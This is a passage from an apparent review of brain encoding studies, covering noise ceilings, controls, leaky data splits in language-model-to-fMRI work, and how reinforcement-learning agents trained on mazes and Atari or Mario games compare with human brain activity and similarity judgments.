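*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

where *I* is the identity matrix. With a single feature this becomes *w* = Σ*xy*/(Σ*x*² + λ). If Σ*xy* is 50 and Σ*x*² is 100, the weight is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 when λ is 100.

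A small λ lets the regression fit noise, while a very large one pushes every prediction towards the average. Researchers choose λ using part of the training data. They then predict recordings not used in the fitting and correlate the predictions with the measurements for each voxel.

### What a correlation of 0.10 means

Correlations in these studies are often low. If the correlation between predicted and recorded activity is 0.10, the predictions account for 0.10² = 0.01, or 1%, of the variance. This could still be a respectable result, because much of an fMRI signal has nothing to do with the stimulus. If noise limits the best possible correlation to 0.25, the model has reached 0.10/0.25, or 40%, of that limit and explained 0.10²/0.25², or 16%, of the variance that any model could explain. A paper could report the same result as 1%, 16% or 40%, so readers need to check which measure each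 one uses before comparing studies.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling if people receive the same stimulus more than once. If a story accounts for 5% of the variance in one recording of a voxel, no model of the story can have an expected correlation with that recording above √0.05, or about 0.22. Averaging five such recordings keeps the story's effect and cuts the variance of independent noise to a fifth, which raises the ceiling to √(0.05/0.24), or about 0.46. Antonello and Huth played their test story to each person five times and averaged the responses.

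When the ceiling is this low, a small error in it changes the model's score a lot. With a ceiling of 0.20 instead of 0.25, the model above would get 50% instead of 40%. Recordings of people playing video games often have no such ceiling, because no two games unfold in the same way, so the raw correlation has to be judged against controls.

### Controls

A network can predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with what it has learned. Each control below tests for one of these reasons.

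| Control | What researchers do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | score the same network with random weights | the architecture or the raw input produces the score without any learning |
| Shuffled time order | break the match in time between features and scans | two slowly changing signals correlate by chance |
| Nuisance variables | add simple measures, such as button presses, to the regression | the network only tracks movements or the amount of stimulation |
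| Matched feature counts | reduce every network to the same number of features | a wider network wins because the regression has more to work with |
| Whole runs held out | test on complete stretches of scanning that the regression never saw | neighbouring scans reveal the answer |

The untrained control matters because random weights can produce a sizeable part of a model's correlation with the brain. Raugel and colleagues tested DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images. With random weights, its average correlation across voxels was 0.03, a third of the 0.09 it reached after training.

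Shuffling individual scans makes the time-order control too easy to pass, because it also destroys the gradual changes that make chance correlations likely. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, suggests shifting the whole recording in time or rearranging it in blocks, which breaks the connection with the stimulus but preserves most of the gradual changes.

Button presses are an especially important confound in games. Pressing a key activates a person's motor cortex, and a game-playing agent's output may predict which key the person will press. The agent could then predict motor activity without representing the game as the person does. To check this, researchers fit one regression with only the button presses and another that also includes the agent's features. The improvement in prediction is what the agent's features add beyond the button presses. Banded ridge regression helps because it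 gives each group of features its own penalty, whereas a single penalty can give a small group too little weight.

Researchers can match feature counts with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. The result may depend on how many directions they keep, so results for several different counts are worth reporting.

Information from the test data can still leak into training when whole runs are held out. Nastase warns researchers to use only the training data when calculating the mean and standard deviation for standardising the features. The strictest held-out tests use an entirely new stimulus or words that never occurred in training.

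### The case for shared computation

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) made an influential case that models that predict brain activity well work similarly to the brain. They scored 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings, focusing on the language network, the brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. GPT-2 XL scored highest and accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better, which they took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Untrained transformers also scored surprisingly high, which suggested that the architecture itself might be brain-like.

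*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tests more directly whether brain-like representations help a model use language, which a correlation across models can't show. It trains models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models did worse on a wide range of language tests, especially those involving meaning and grammar. This is good evidence that the information shared with the brain is useful, but weaker evidence of shared computation. Removing general information about language would probably harm both the brain predictions and the test scores, even if the brain and the model used that information differently.

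### Leaky data splits

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Two contain fMRI recordings, one of people reading short passages and the other of people listening to stories. The third contains recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people read isolated sentences.

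The original analysis had randomly assigned individual samples to the training and test sets, so the regression could be trained on a passage's first, second and fourth sentences and tested on its third. Brain activity changes gradually, so the recording for the third sentence resembles those for the second and fourth partly because they are close in time. A regression can use this resemblance to predict the recording without any information about the words.

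To show how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline with no information about language. It gives nearby moments in the same passage similar features and moments in different passages unrelated ones. With shuffled data, this baseline predicted the passage recordings better than GPT-2 XL did. Holding out whole passages also reversed the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers, so that the middle layers predicted best instead of the early and late ones.

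*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026; earlier version circulated in 2025 as *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*) extended the analysis to 45 models. When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out, models that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2, no longer had a consistent advantage over models that also use the words that follow. The link with next-word prediction also disappeared once the comparison excluded static word embeddings such as GloVe.

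The way researchers combined activations across a sentence had a similar effect. In the passage data, left-to-right models did significantly better than two-way models in 51.1% of comparisons when the researchers used only the last token. When they used the average or sum of all tokens, the share fell below 10%. Researchers who tried only one method could have mistaken its effect for a difference between the models.

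### How much simple features explain

Holding out whole passages removed the leak but left another problem, since simple properties of the text could explain much of the remaining score. Feghhi and colleagues measured this by comparing regressions with and without the language model:

share explained = 1 − (*R*²ₛₗ − *R*²ₛ)/*R*²ₗ

Here *R*²ₛ is the variance explained by the simple features, *R*²ₗ by the language model, and *R*²ₛₗ by both together. If these were 2.8%, 3.0% and 3.4%, adding the language model to the simple features would raise the variance explained by 0.6 percentage points. The simple features would then account for 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 80%, of the variance the language model explains.

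Sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98.4% of untrained GPT-2 XL's score at predicting brain activity in one reading experiment and 100% in the other. The model's activations reflected both, even with random weights. The researchers summed the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, so longer sentences had larger totals. GPT-2 also adds a vector for each token's position to its input, which gives sentences in the same position similar activations. Neither effect suggests that the transformer architecture is brain-like.

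The table shows how much of trained GPT-2 XL's score the simple features accounted for as the researchers added more of them.

| Features | 384-sentence experiment | 243-sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| plus one fixed vector for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| plus separate vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

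The large increase from adding word vectors is relevant to concept structure because these vectors encode which words have similar meanings. Little of the score is then left to be explained by how GPT-2 XL processes words in context. But even the contribution of word meaning is hard to isolate in these recordings. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and the number of words accounted for about 55% of the score of GloVe's word vectors.

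Position may also be more than a confound in the electrode data. Activity in these recordings rises over the course of a sentence, possibly because the reader is putting its meaning together. Removing everything that correlates with position could therefore remove part of the language processing that researchers want to study.

### Replies to the critiques

Nastase, who builds encoding models of people listening to stories, reviewed the 2025 version of the paper by Hadidi and colleagues. He agreed that the shuffled splits were a mistake but objected to drawing general conclusions from these recordings. The three datasets had only ten, five and five participants, and much of the material was short and artificial. The analysis also covered only the language network. Nastase pointed out that this network may respond strongly to every sentence, which would leave little variation for a language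 model to predict, and that language models also predict activity in many voxels outside it.

His main counterexample was Caucheteux and King (2022), which had already found the link with next-word prediction in fMRI recordings of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95. Antonello and Huth also found it, with a correlation of 0.847 across their 97 sets of features.

In the published paper, Hadidi and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the three datasets and acknowledge that studies with more people and longer stories often find the link. They also reviewed 28 language studies that used other datasets, and only one had shuffled its data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that correlations between language models and fMRI remain after reducing the number of dimensions, and that they are specific to models trained on human language.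 Faulty data splits and large numbers of features therefore seem unlikely to explain all the agreement between language models and the brain.

These replies support the finding that language models predict brain activity, but they don't establish why they do. Antonello and Huth measured how well each set of features predicted the activations of an English-to-German translation system. This measure had a correlation of 0.780 with brain predictivity, meaning how well the features predicted brain activity, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German. The reasoning that links next-word prediction to the brain would also suggest that the brain translates English into German. A more plausible explanation is that good features capture many aspects of language, which makes them useful for translation, next-word prediction and predicting the brain. The features' general usefulness for predicting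 one another had a correlation of 0.864 with brain predictivity, about as strong as the correlation for next-word prediction.

Antonello and Huth's comparison of layers supports the same conclusion. GPT-2's last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but the layers that best predicted brain activity were between 60% and 80% of the way through the network. In the small version, the twelfth and last layer explained nothing about brain activity that the ninth did not. They argue only that encoding scores are not evidence for prediction in the brain, which might still occur but which fMRI might be too slow or coarse to detect.

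More recent studies also find a robust correlation, but its cause remains in doubt. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that transformers predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither the unexpectedness of each word nor the effective number of dimensions in each layer reproduced the pattern of prediction scores across layers. For vision, Höfling et al. (2026) report in *Only Brains Align with Brains* that models with nearly the same score for one brain region can differ sharply in their patterns of alignment across regions. They argue that such scores may be enough to show that a model is useful for prediction, but that claims that it computes like the brain need stronger evidence.

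A high encoding score is therefore best read as evidence that a linear transformation of the network's activations can recover information that varies with brain activity. The next question for concept structure is whether that information also determines which things people judge to be alike.

### Judgments and brain scans from the same eight people

*Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested this directly using the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains detailed fMRI recordings of eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs. All eight also spent up to 45 minutes on a multi-arrangement task with the same 100 photographs, which produced a similarity value for each of the 4,950 pairs for each person.

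The researchers made a corresponding table from each person's brain activity, counting two photographs as similar if they produced similar patterns across 19 visual areas. They then compared the two tables using RSA. The rank correlation averaged only 0.146 but was statistically significant in all eight people, so the brain recordings contained some information about perceived similarity.

Each person also had an encoding model, fitted to about 9,000 other photographs. Its predicted activity for the 100 photographs correlated with the person's judgments at 0.198, more strongly than the recordings themselves did. Chong and colleagues suggest this is because the predictions contain less noise. Another possible reason is that the encoder starts from the features of a vision model, which might already resemble human judgments more than activity in the visual cortex does.

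The second explanation is plausible because DreamSim, a vision model trained on other people's similarity judgments, correlated with the eight people's judgments at 0.245 without using their brain data. A model can therefore match someone's judgments better than recordings of that person's visual cortex can.

Some of the gap must come from noise, since the arrangements took only one session and fMRI is never perfectly reliable. But noise in the judgments can't be the main reason for the encoder's low score of 0.198. The correlation rose to 0.377 on held-out photographs when the researchers trained the encoders further to match similarities from a version of DreamSim adjusted to each person, so the judgments were evidently consistent enough to allow a much better match.

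The further training also reduced the encoders' accuracy at predicting brain activity by an average of 9.2%. This drop is modest compared with the near doubling of the match with judgments, but it shows that improving one score can lower the other.

If brain activity and judgments had the same structure, two people with similar brain responses should also arrange the photographs similarly. Chong and colleagues also tested this across the 28 pairs formed by their eight participants and found no reliable relationship (a correlation of −0.19). The sample is too small to rule one out, and they cite an earlier study by Charest and colleagues (2014) that did find individual brain patterns related to perceived similarity.

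Brain activity and similarity judgments are therefore different standards of human-likeness, at least for photographs and visual cortex. People may base their judgments partly on what they know about the objects, and that knowledge could depend on brain areas outside the 19 in this study. Visual cortex also responds to details that people might ignore when arranging photographs, such as where an edge falls in the image. An agent that predicts a player's brain activity well could still group objects in ways that the player would find strange.

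## Why concept-similarity tests are rarely run on reinforcement learning agents

Neuroscientists have compared game-trained agents with the brain since at least 2021, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain* (Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues) tested how well networks that had learned a 3D computer game predicted activity in visual areas. Tests against human judgments of which concepts are alike are much harder to find, and no published study appears to have scored an agent trained only by reward on a broad set of these judgments, like the one for THINGS. The studies that come closest are about colour.

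### Colour names

In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of agents to talk about colours. One agent sees a colour chip and sends a word, and the other guesses the chip. The words mean nothing at first, but after training each one covers a region of colours. The researchers compared these vocabularies with the World Color Survey, a collection of colour names from 110 languages. For a given number of words, the agents' vocabularies resembled the human ones in how efficiently they conveyed colours and how well they grouped similar colours.

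However, the reward already contained human colour similarity, calculated as exp(−0.001*d*²), where *d* is the distance between two colours in CIELAB. This colour space is designed so that distances roughly match the differences people see. Colours 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90, and colours 50 units apart 0.08. The study therefore shows that reward can turn human similarities into human-like categories, but not that it can produce those similarities.

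Later colour studies also gave their agents something besides reward. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022) looked for the agent that best matched each of the 110 languages, and found that matching them all required varying a penalty on the complexity of the agents' messages. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (2025), Tucker, Shah and colleagues also had agents name objects in photographs, and limiting complexity brought their names closer to those of English speakers. The agents in *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) learned human colour names from examples before RL. They then learned to use more specific names when the colours were hard to tell apart, as people do.

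*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) compares a learning agent with human similarity judgments, but the agent's similarities came from language models and stayed fixed. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also cite earlier work that found representational alignment in RL tasks involving people and robots.

### The practical obstacles

An agent trained on one game has never encountered most of the objects in THINGS. Researchers can solve this by putting pictures of real objects into the game. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained agents to survive in a simulated field containing ten classes of food and poison. In the hardest version, each class was a category of photographs from CIFAR-10, which includes cats, frogs and trucks. Training one model typically took about two and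 a half days, and the agents still had much more trouble telling the photographs apart than simpler images. Ten categories are also far too few for a test on the scale of THINGS.

The agent can't answer questions, but this problem is easier to work around. Researchers can run the odd-one-out test on its activations instead, or train a separate network to answer questions from those activations.

A harder problem is that an agent's inputs are moments in a sequence rather than single items. Averaging over many scenes can help isolate an object, such as a key, but a recurrent state also carries traces of earlier events. Researchers can control those events, though they then learn how the agent represents a key in those circumstances, which may differ from how it represents keys in general.

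Many of these networks are also small. For example, the maze agents described below had two convolutional layers followed by two layers of 128 units. Size may not matter much, since it had little effect on how well vision models matched people. A bigger limitation is that researchers often train a new network for each game, so a finding may apply only to that game. Training one agent on many games would address this, but it would take more computation.

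Separately trained copies of an agent may differ too. Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*, compared networks with the same architecture but different training objectives. They trained three copies of each network except the RL one, which they could train only once. The copies of each non-RL network had very similar dissimilarity matrices, but copies of an RL network may not. In the foraging study, some copies with small layers never learned the task and stood still. Training several copies solves this problem if researchers have the resources.

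The last obstacle is that an agent's activations mix what it sees with what it is about to do. Lindsay and colleagues studied an RL network that processed images for a simulated rodent. The similarities between images resembled those between the raw pixels in the network's early layers, but became more like the similarities between the rodent's actions in later layers. Researchers could use an earlier layer, but it would mostly reflect appearance. They can't remove this obstacle completely, because learning from reward tends to make an agent organise what it sees around what it should do.

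### When two states are equivalent

A state is the situation an agent is in at one moment. Two states are action-equivalent if the same action is best in both. They are value-equivalent if the best possible behavior from either state gives the same expected total future reward.

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) introduces its theory with a four-square grid that shows the difference. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and the goal is the top-right square. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9.

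| Square | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| bottom left | up or right | 0.9 |
| bottom right | up | 1 |
| top left | right | 1 |

The bottom-right and top-left squares have the same value but require different actions. The two bottom squares have different values, but moving up is a best action in both. Putting a picture of a dog in one square and a picture of a truck in another would not change any square's value or best actions.

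The bottom-right and top-left squares are also equivalent in a stricter sense. Flipping the grid along the diagonal through the goal swaps them, and the task stays the same if up also swaps with right and down with left. If σ is this flip, then for every state *s*, action *a* and next state *s*′:

*P*(σ*s*, σ*a*, σ*s*′) = *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) and *r*(σ*s*, σ*a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*)

Here *P* is the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ after action *a*, and *r* is the reward. A mapping that merges states in this way is called an MDP homomorphism, after the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an RL task. This mapping reduces the grid from four states to three. An older definition, bisimulation, doesn't allow actions to be relabelled, so each action must have equivalent results in both states. It would keep the two squares separate, because moving up earns the reward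 from only one of them.

An agent loses no reward by treating equivalent states alike, and doing so can speed up learning because what the agent learns in one state also applies in the other. Halvagal and colleagues found that a simple learner solved a maze faster after they had merged the maze's equivalent states. But a network can earn the same reward without merging them, because it can represent two states differently and still produce the same output for both.

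Tucker and colleagues give an example of how this can produce unfamiliar categories. A passenger has only two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. If all that matters is driving straight, the best two words are "straight" and "veering", which puts a sharp left and a sharp right in the same category. If the passenger wants to convey the angle as accurately as possible, the best two words divide the circle in half, for example into left and right. That division is less useful for driving straight but more useful for other tasks.

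### Different algorithms merge different states

Halvagal and colleagues tested which equivalences agents learn. Their main task was a maze, based on one used with mice, in which the agent makes six two-way choices to reach a goal. They trained two agents on overhead images of the maze. One used DQN, which estimates the future reward from each action. The other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and estimates values mainly to stabilize learning. The networks differed only in their output layers, and both agents learned to solve the maze.

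The researchers then recorded the activations for every position and used the similarity tables from RSA to compare pairs of symmetric positions, which were equivalent under the homomorphism, with pairs of positions that had the same best action. In the DQN agent, training produced high similarity between symmetric positions and low similarity between positions with the same best action. The PPO agent showed the opposite pattern.

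Overlap between symmetric pairs and pairs that share a best action doesn't explain this result. Only 2.4% of all pairs were symmetric, while 30% shared a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, which could explain a little action similarity in DQN. But only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were symmetric, so symmetry can't explain the pattern in PPO.

DQN also differs from PPO in learning from a store of past experience rather than from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effect of the data source from that of the learning objective, the researchers trained a third agent with Deep SARSA, which estimates values, as DQN does, but learns from its current policy, as PPO does. In a smaller maze, its representations resembled DQN's. This is good evidence that the objective matters more than the data source, though it comes from one kind of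 maze.

The researchers also found a similar but weaker difference in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in the video game Pong. They couldn't work out all the equivalent states in these tasks, so they used mirror images as a partial substitute.

| Task | Pairs with raised similarity in DQN | Pairs with raised similarity in PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | symmetric positions | same best action |
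| CartPole | mirror images, same chosen action | same chosen action |
| Pong | mirror images, slightly | same chosen action, in late layers only |

Halvagal and colleagues attribute the maze result to DQN's accurate encoding of value, which in this maze happens to group positions the same way the homomorphism does. The result therefore doesn't show that DQN had discovered the symmetry itself.

They also tested whether the difference affects later learning by training agents on one of three Atari games and then on another. Pretraining improved DQN's average score in five of the six combinations and PPO's in only one. Most gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and each combination had only three runs. DQN's largest change was a drop in score when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong and the direction of the symmetry changed. The researchers describe the link between symmetry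 and transfer as a correlation.

Finally, they gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a text version of a smaller maze. In all six prompt formats, its activations were similar for positions with the same best action. The activations clearly reflected the maze's symmetry only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, and did so more weakly when it gave an ordered list of connections. The similarities between a language model's activations can therefore also depend on the task and on how the prompt describes it.

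None of these experiments included human judgments, and people who had learned the same maze might group its positions by value too. But the results suggest that a human-likeness score for one RL agent may not apply to another, even if both learned the same game equally well. The study also leaves out model-based agents and agents with a recurrent state, and the researchers say they would need to extend their method to cover them.

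### Agents that need finer distinctions

Two states that are equivalent in one task may not be equivalent in another, so training on several tasks should discourage an agent from merging them. The simulated rodent had four tasks, including escaping from a bowl and finding orbs in a maze. Lindsay and colleagues found that its visual network's activations for most pairs of images were almost unrelated. In the last layer, it took 22 dimensions to account for 85% of the variation, compared with between one and two in a network with the same architecture trained only to predict the next reward.

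This suggests that learning to earn reward can preserve many more distinctions than learning to predict it. It is weaker evidence for the effect of training on multiple tasks, because the study had no agent trained on just one task, and untrained networks also had high-dimensional last layers. More distinctions don't necessarily make an agent more human-like. If an agent represents almost every pair of images as equally dissimilar, it has little concept structure to compare with people's.

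There is stronger evidence that learning to predict future observations helps an agent retain information about objects. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) placed agents in a virtual room containing objects such as chairs and teddy bears, drawn from 50 shapes and ten colours. The agents earned one point for each new object they visited, whatever it was. A separate network used each agent's recurrent state to try to answer questions, without affecting how the agent learned.

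| Training | Shape questions | Colour questions |
|---|---|---|
| reward only | 4% | 10% |
| reward and telling real future observations from false ones | 6% | 8% |
| reward and predicting future images in pixels | 72% | 81% |
| no view of the room (baseline) | 4% | 10% |

The reward-only agent did no better than the baseline on these questions, even when the researchers used a more powerful network to extract the answers. This is what value equivalence would predict, since every new object was worth the same. Predicting pixels made a large difference, but the other prediction task did not.

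The researchers scored the answers at the end of each 30-second episode, when the object in question might be out of view. The reward-only agent could therefore have represented an object's shape while looking at it and then lost the information. The pixel-predicting agent's 72% score shows that its state distinguished many of the shapes, but an agent could distinguish all 50 without representing a chair as more similar to a table than to a teddy bear.

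## What has been measured in game-playing agents

Researchers have compared game-playing agents with people by predicting players' brain activity and button presses, checking whether agents and people attend to the same parts of the screen, and looking for human-named concepts in agents' activations. Most of this work shows what information agents and people share, not whether they group things in the same way. A brain study of Atari games comes closest to testing grouping.

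### Brain activity during Atari games

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, scanned the brains of six people as each spent 4.5 hours playing Pong, Space Invaders and the driving game Enduro. They fed the recorded screens to DQN agents that had learned the games without human data, and used the activations in the agents' four hidden layers to predict the players' brain activity.

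The predictions were better in the dorsal visual stream, which helps people use vision to guide movement, than in the ventral stream, which is more involved in recognising objects. They also extended into motor areas.

The researchers compared each agent with four controls: the players' movements, the main components of the screen's pixels, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the screens, and a DQN agent trained on a different game. The agent trained on the same game beat all four controls in five of the six players. The reconstruction network and the agent trained on a different game also did better than the pixel components, so part of the score came from features that don't depend on learning the game. The researchers didn't include an untrained agent as a control, so it isn't clear how much of the score came from the architecture.

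A linear decoder could also be used to determine from the agents' activations whether a player was moving left or right. It was correct 84% of the time in Enduro, 75% in Pong and 68% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing.

For Pong, Cross and colleagues also used RSA, to compare moments in the game. They labelled each frame with the paddles' positions and the ball's position and velocity, and counted two moments as similar if these values were close. The resulting dissimilarity matrix correlated only 0.06 with the matrix from the raw pixels, but 0.53 and 0.55 with the matrices from the agent's last two hidden layers. In all six players, the matrices from visual, parietal and motor areas of the brain correlated significantly with those from the labels and from both layers.

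This is good evidence that the agent and the brain shared some similarity structure. But it consists of a few quantities that anyone has to track to play Pong, so it provides little evidence about distinctions that people make but the game doesn't require.

The researchers used the other two games to test whether the brain ignores differences that don't affect play. In Enduro, the weather and the time of day change the colours on the screen, but a car ahead requires the same move by day or night. The researchers measured how strongly each of the 64 filters (feature detectors) in the agent's third layer reflected these changes, and how well it predicted activity in each brain area. Filters that did not respond to the weather were more useful for predicting activity in parietal areas than in early visual areas. A filter that detected cars and the sides of the road was among the best predictors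 for every player, while one that detected the score display was among the worst for five of the six.

These results fit the idea that learning from reward favours merging situations that require the same action, and they suggest that parts of the human brain do something similar during play. The evidence is indirect because it comes from which filters predicted activity in a brain area rather than from the similarities within that area.

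### Stronger agents and agents with memory

If agents share useful representations with people, better agents might match people more closely. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026) tested this by comparing three agents with 23 people who played Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro in a scanner. The baseline was a basic DQN agent like the one in the earlier study. The other two agents were Ape-X, which learns from many copies of the game at once, and SEED, which also has a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent layer that carries information from earlier frames.

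*Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, used these three types of agent to predict button presses in a different group of 23 people. The researchers fitted a regression from the agents' estimated action values to the players' actions, after smoothing both over time. The table combines the agents' game scores from the brain study with the correlations from the button-press study.

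| | Baseline DQN | Ape-X | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frames | 60 million | 800 million | 40 billion |
| Breakout score (people: 70) | 43 | 470 | 768 |
| Space Invaders score (people: 1,347) | 761 | 2,571 | 3,627 |
| Enduro score (people: 313; maximum: 500) | 373 | 500 | 500 |
| Correlation with button presses, Breakout | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Correlation with button presses, Space Invaders | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
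| Correlation with button presses, Enduro | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

SEED predicted button presses best, and it also predicted brain activity best in all five regions studied, from early visual cortex to the lateral prefrontal cortex. Ape-X scored about 11 times as many points as the baseline in Breakout and predicted button presses significantly better than the baseline in two of the three games, but it predicted brain activity hardly any better.

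SEED's memory is one plausible reason for its advantage in predicting brain activity. All three agents' early layers predicted brain activity about equally well, and most of the difference came from the layer after SEED's LSTM. This layer improved predictions more in parietal and premotor areas than in early visual cortex. But SEED also had more units, received the reward as an input and had 50 times as much training as Ape-X.

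Haberland and colleagues argue that the amount of training probably had a limited effect, because they stopped training the other agents only when those agents' scores no longer improved. The baseline and Ape-X had similar brain results even though Ape-X had about 13 times as much training, which supports this argument. Still, the cleanest test would be to train SEED again without its memory.

The agents predicted activity in visual and motor areas better than raw pixels or button presses did, except in a small part of the motor cortex. The architecture alone was not enough to predict brain activity. As in the earlier study, predictions were better in dorsal areas than in ventral ones, although the researchers warn that differences in the regions' size and signal quality make this comparison less certain.

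### One network trained for different objectives

These studies don't isolate the effect of learning from reward. Paugam and colleagues (2026), in *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, tried to do so by giving the same small convolutional network different training objectives. Five people each played Super Mario Bros. for about 15 hours in a scanner. The researchers trained versions of the network on screens from 20 of the game's levels, using three objectives:

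- reinforcement learning with PPO, which rewarded moving right and scoring points and penalised losing time or lives
- imitation, which meant predicting the buttons that one particular player pressed
- image features, which meant predicting how ResNet, a much larger network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, responded to the same screens

The image-features version let the researchers test a vision objective without changing the architecture or the training images. They also tested an untrained version and the original ResNet. For each one, they fitted an encoding model to predict activity in about 1,100 brain regions and tested it on new playthroughs of the same 20 levels.

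PPO did best, followed by imitation, image features and the untrained version, which had random weights. These differences were statistically significant in nearly all layers and players, but amounted to less than one percentage point of the variance in brain activity. One reviewer estimated that reward and imitation improved the score by one to two points, compared with 6% or 7% for the untrained version. Even by that estimate, the untrained version would get about three-quarters of the trained agent's score.

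The original ResNet did no better than the untrained version. Even without training, the network's activations contained information about what was on the screen. The untrained version's score was not just chance, because it fell to almost zero when the researchers shuffled the input.

The objective also made little difference to which parts of the brain the networks predicted, although the researchers had expected learning to act to help most in sensorimotor and attention areas. The maps of prediction scores varied much more between players than between networks. Different networks' maps for the same player had an average correlation of 0.97, while the same network's maps for different players had a correlation of 0.62.

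The PPO agent's predictions of brain activity improved somewhat as training took it further in the game, and the imitation networks showed the same trend. But across the 20 levels, the fully trained PPO agent did not predict brain activity best on the levels it played best. PPO and the imitation networks tended to predict well on the same levels, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. Something about the levels, such as what they looked like or what players did in them, evidently affected the score more than the agent's skill did.

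### New levels and the console's memory

The results were much worse on two levels that the researchers had kept out of training. Some scores were negative, which is possible because of how the measure works:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is the recorded activity, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average activity. A negative R² means predicting the average every time would have been more accurate. The network trained on image features often had a negative R². PPO did best on average, followed by the untrained version and then imitation.

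An earlier test on the same players shows that a good score on familiar levels can mean little. In *Brittle Brain Encoding*, Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025) used a PPO agent, an untrained network and the game console's raw memory, whose 13,321 values record everything happening in the game. They randomly compressed these values to 3,872 features, the same number they took from each network.

On familiar levels, the PPO agent predicted brain activity slightly better than the untrained network, which did slightly better than the memory. All three reached an R² of about 0.3 in the best-predicted regions. On new levels, all three scores dropped sharply, usually by more than they had differed from one another.

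A console's memory can predict a player's brain activity because it contains the positions of Mario, his enemies and the scenery, which affect what the player sees and does. Since nobody would claim that this memory represents the game as a person does, it is a useful control for any game study. If an agent predicts brain activity only slightly better than the memory does, that is little evidence that the agent contains more than information about the current state of the game.

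### What the reviewers questioned

The journal *eLife* published three reviews with the 2026 preprint, which the researchers have not yet revised. All three reviewers think the advantage from reward is small, but they disagree about what the failure on new levels means.

The first reviewer argues that training the networks can't be the main cause, because the untrained version failed too. The problem may instead be the regression that links each network to the brain. Paugam and colleagues accept that the regression contributed. The third reviewer finds this hard to reconcile with the good results on the test playthroughs, since the regression wasn't fitted to those or to the new levels. This reviewer suspects that the two levels were unusual or that the analysis contained an error.

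The regression still seems a plausible explanation. It was trained on other playthroughs of the same 20 levels, so it could rely on scenery and sequences of events that recurred in the test playthroughs but not in the new levels. This doesn't rule out the third reviewer's explanations, and two levels are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The reviewers also say the PPO agent may not have finished learning. The preprint doesn't include training curves. It also doesn't compare the agent's game scores with the players', a comparison Tomov and colleagues made in a brain study of simple grid games. If the agent was still a poor player, the study may underestimate how much reward can change a network's match with the brain.

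For concept structure, the most useful suggestion is to compare the networks' representations directly, using RSA or CKA. Networks could have similar brain scores because they learned similar representations, or because a flexible regression can predict brain activity about equally well from very different ones. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### An earlier result in the opposite order

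*What is a good model for brain encoding in a videogame task?* (Paugam, Lajoie and Bellec, 2024) found that ResNet, an image classifier, predicted brain activity better than a PPO agent or VideoGPT, a network trained to predict the next part of a gameplay video. The average R² was 0.059 for ResNet, 0.050 for the PPO agent and 0.048 for VideoGPT. ResNet also did best on new levels, where VideoGPT's score fell to chance.

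The researchers suggested that ResNet had learned richer features from its more varied training images. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of pretrained ResNet did no better than an untrained network in the later study, so the change must have come from something else. In 2024, the researchers chose the best layer for each network and reduced every layer to 1,000 components. In 2026, they used one preselected layer of ResNet, handled the delay in the brain's response differently and had more scanning data. The PPO agents were also trained separately.

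Any of these differences could have contributed. The ranking of reward and image classification changed between two studies of the same game by largely the same group, so neither ranking is strong evidence about which objective produces more human-like representations.

### Object recognition areas in monkeys

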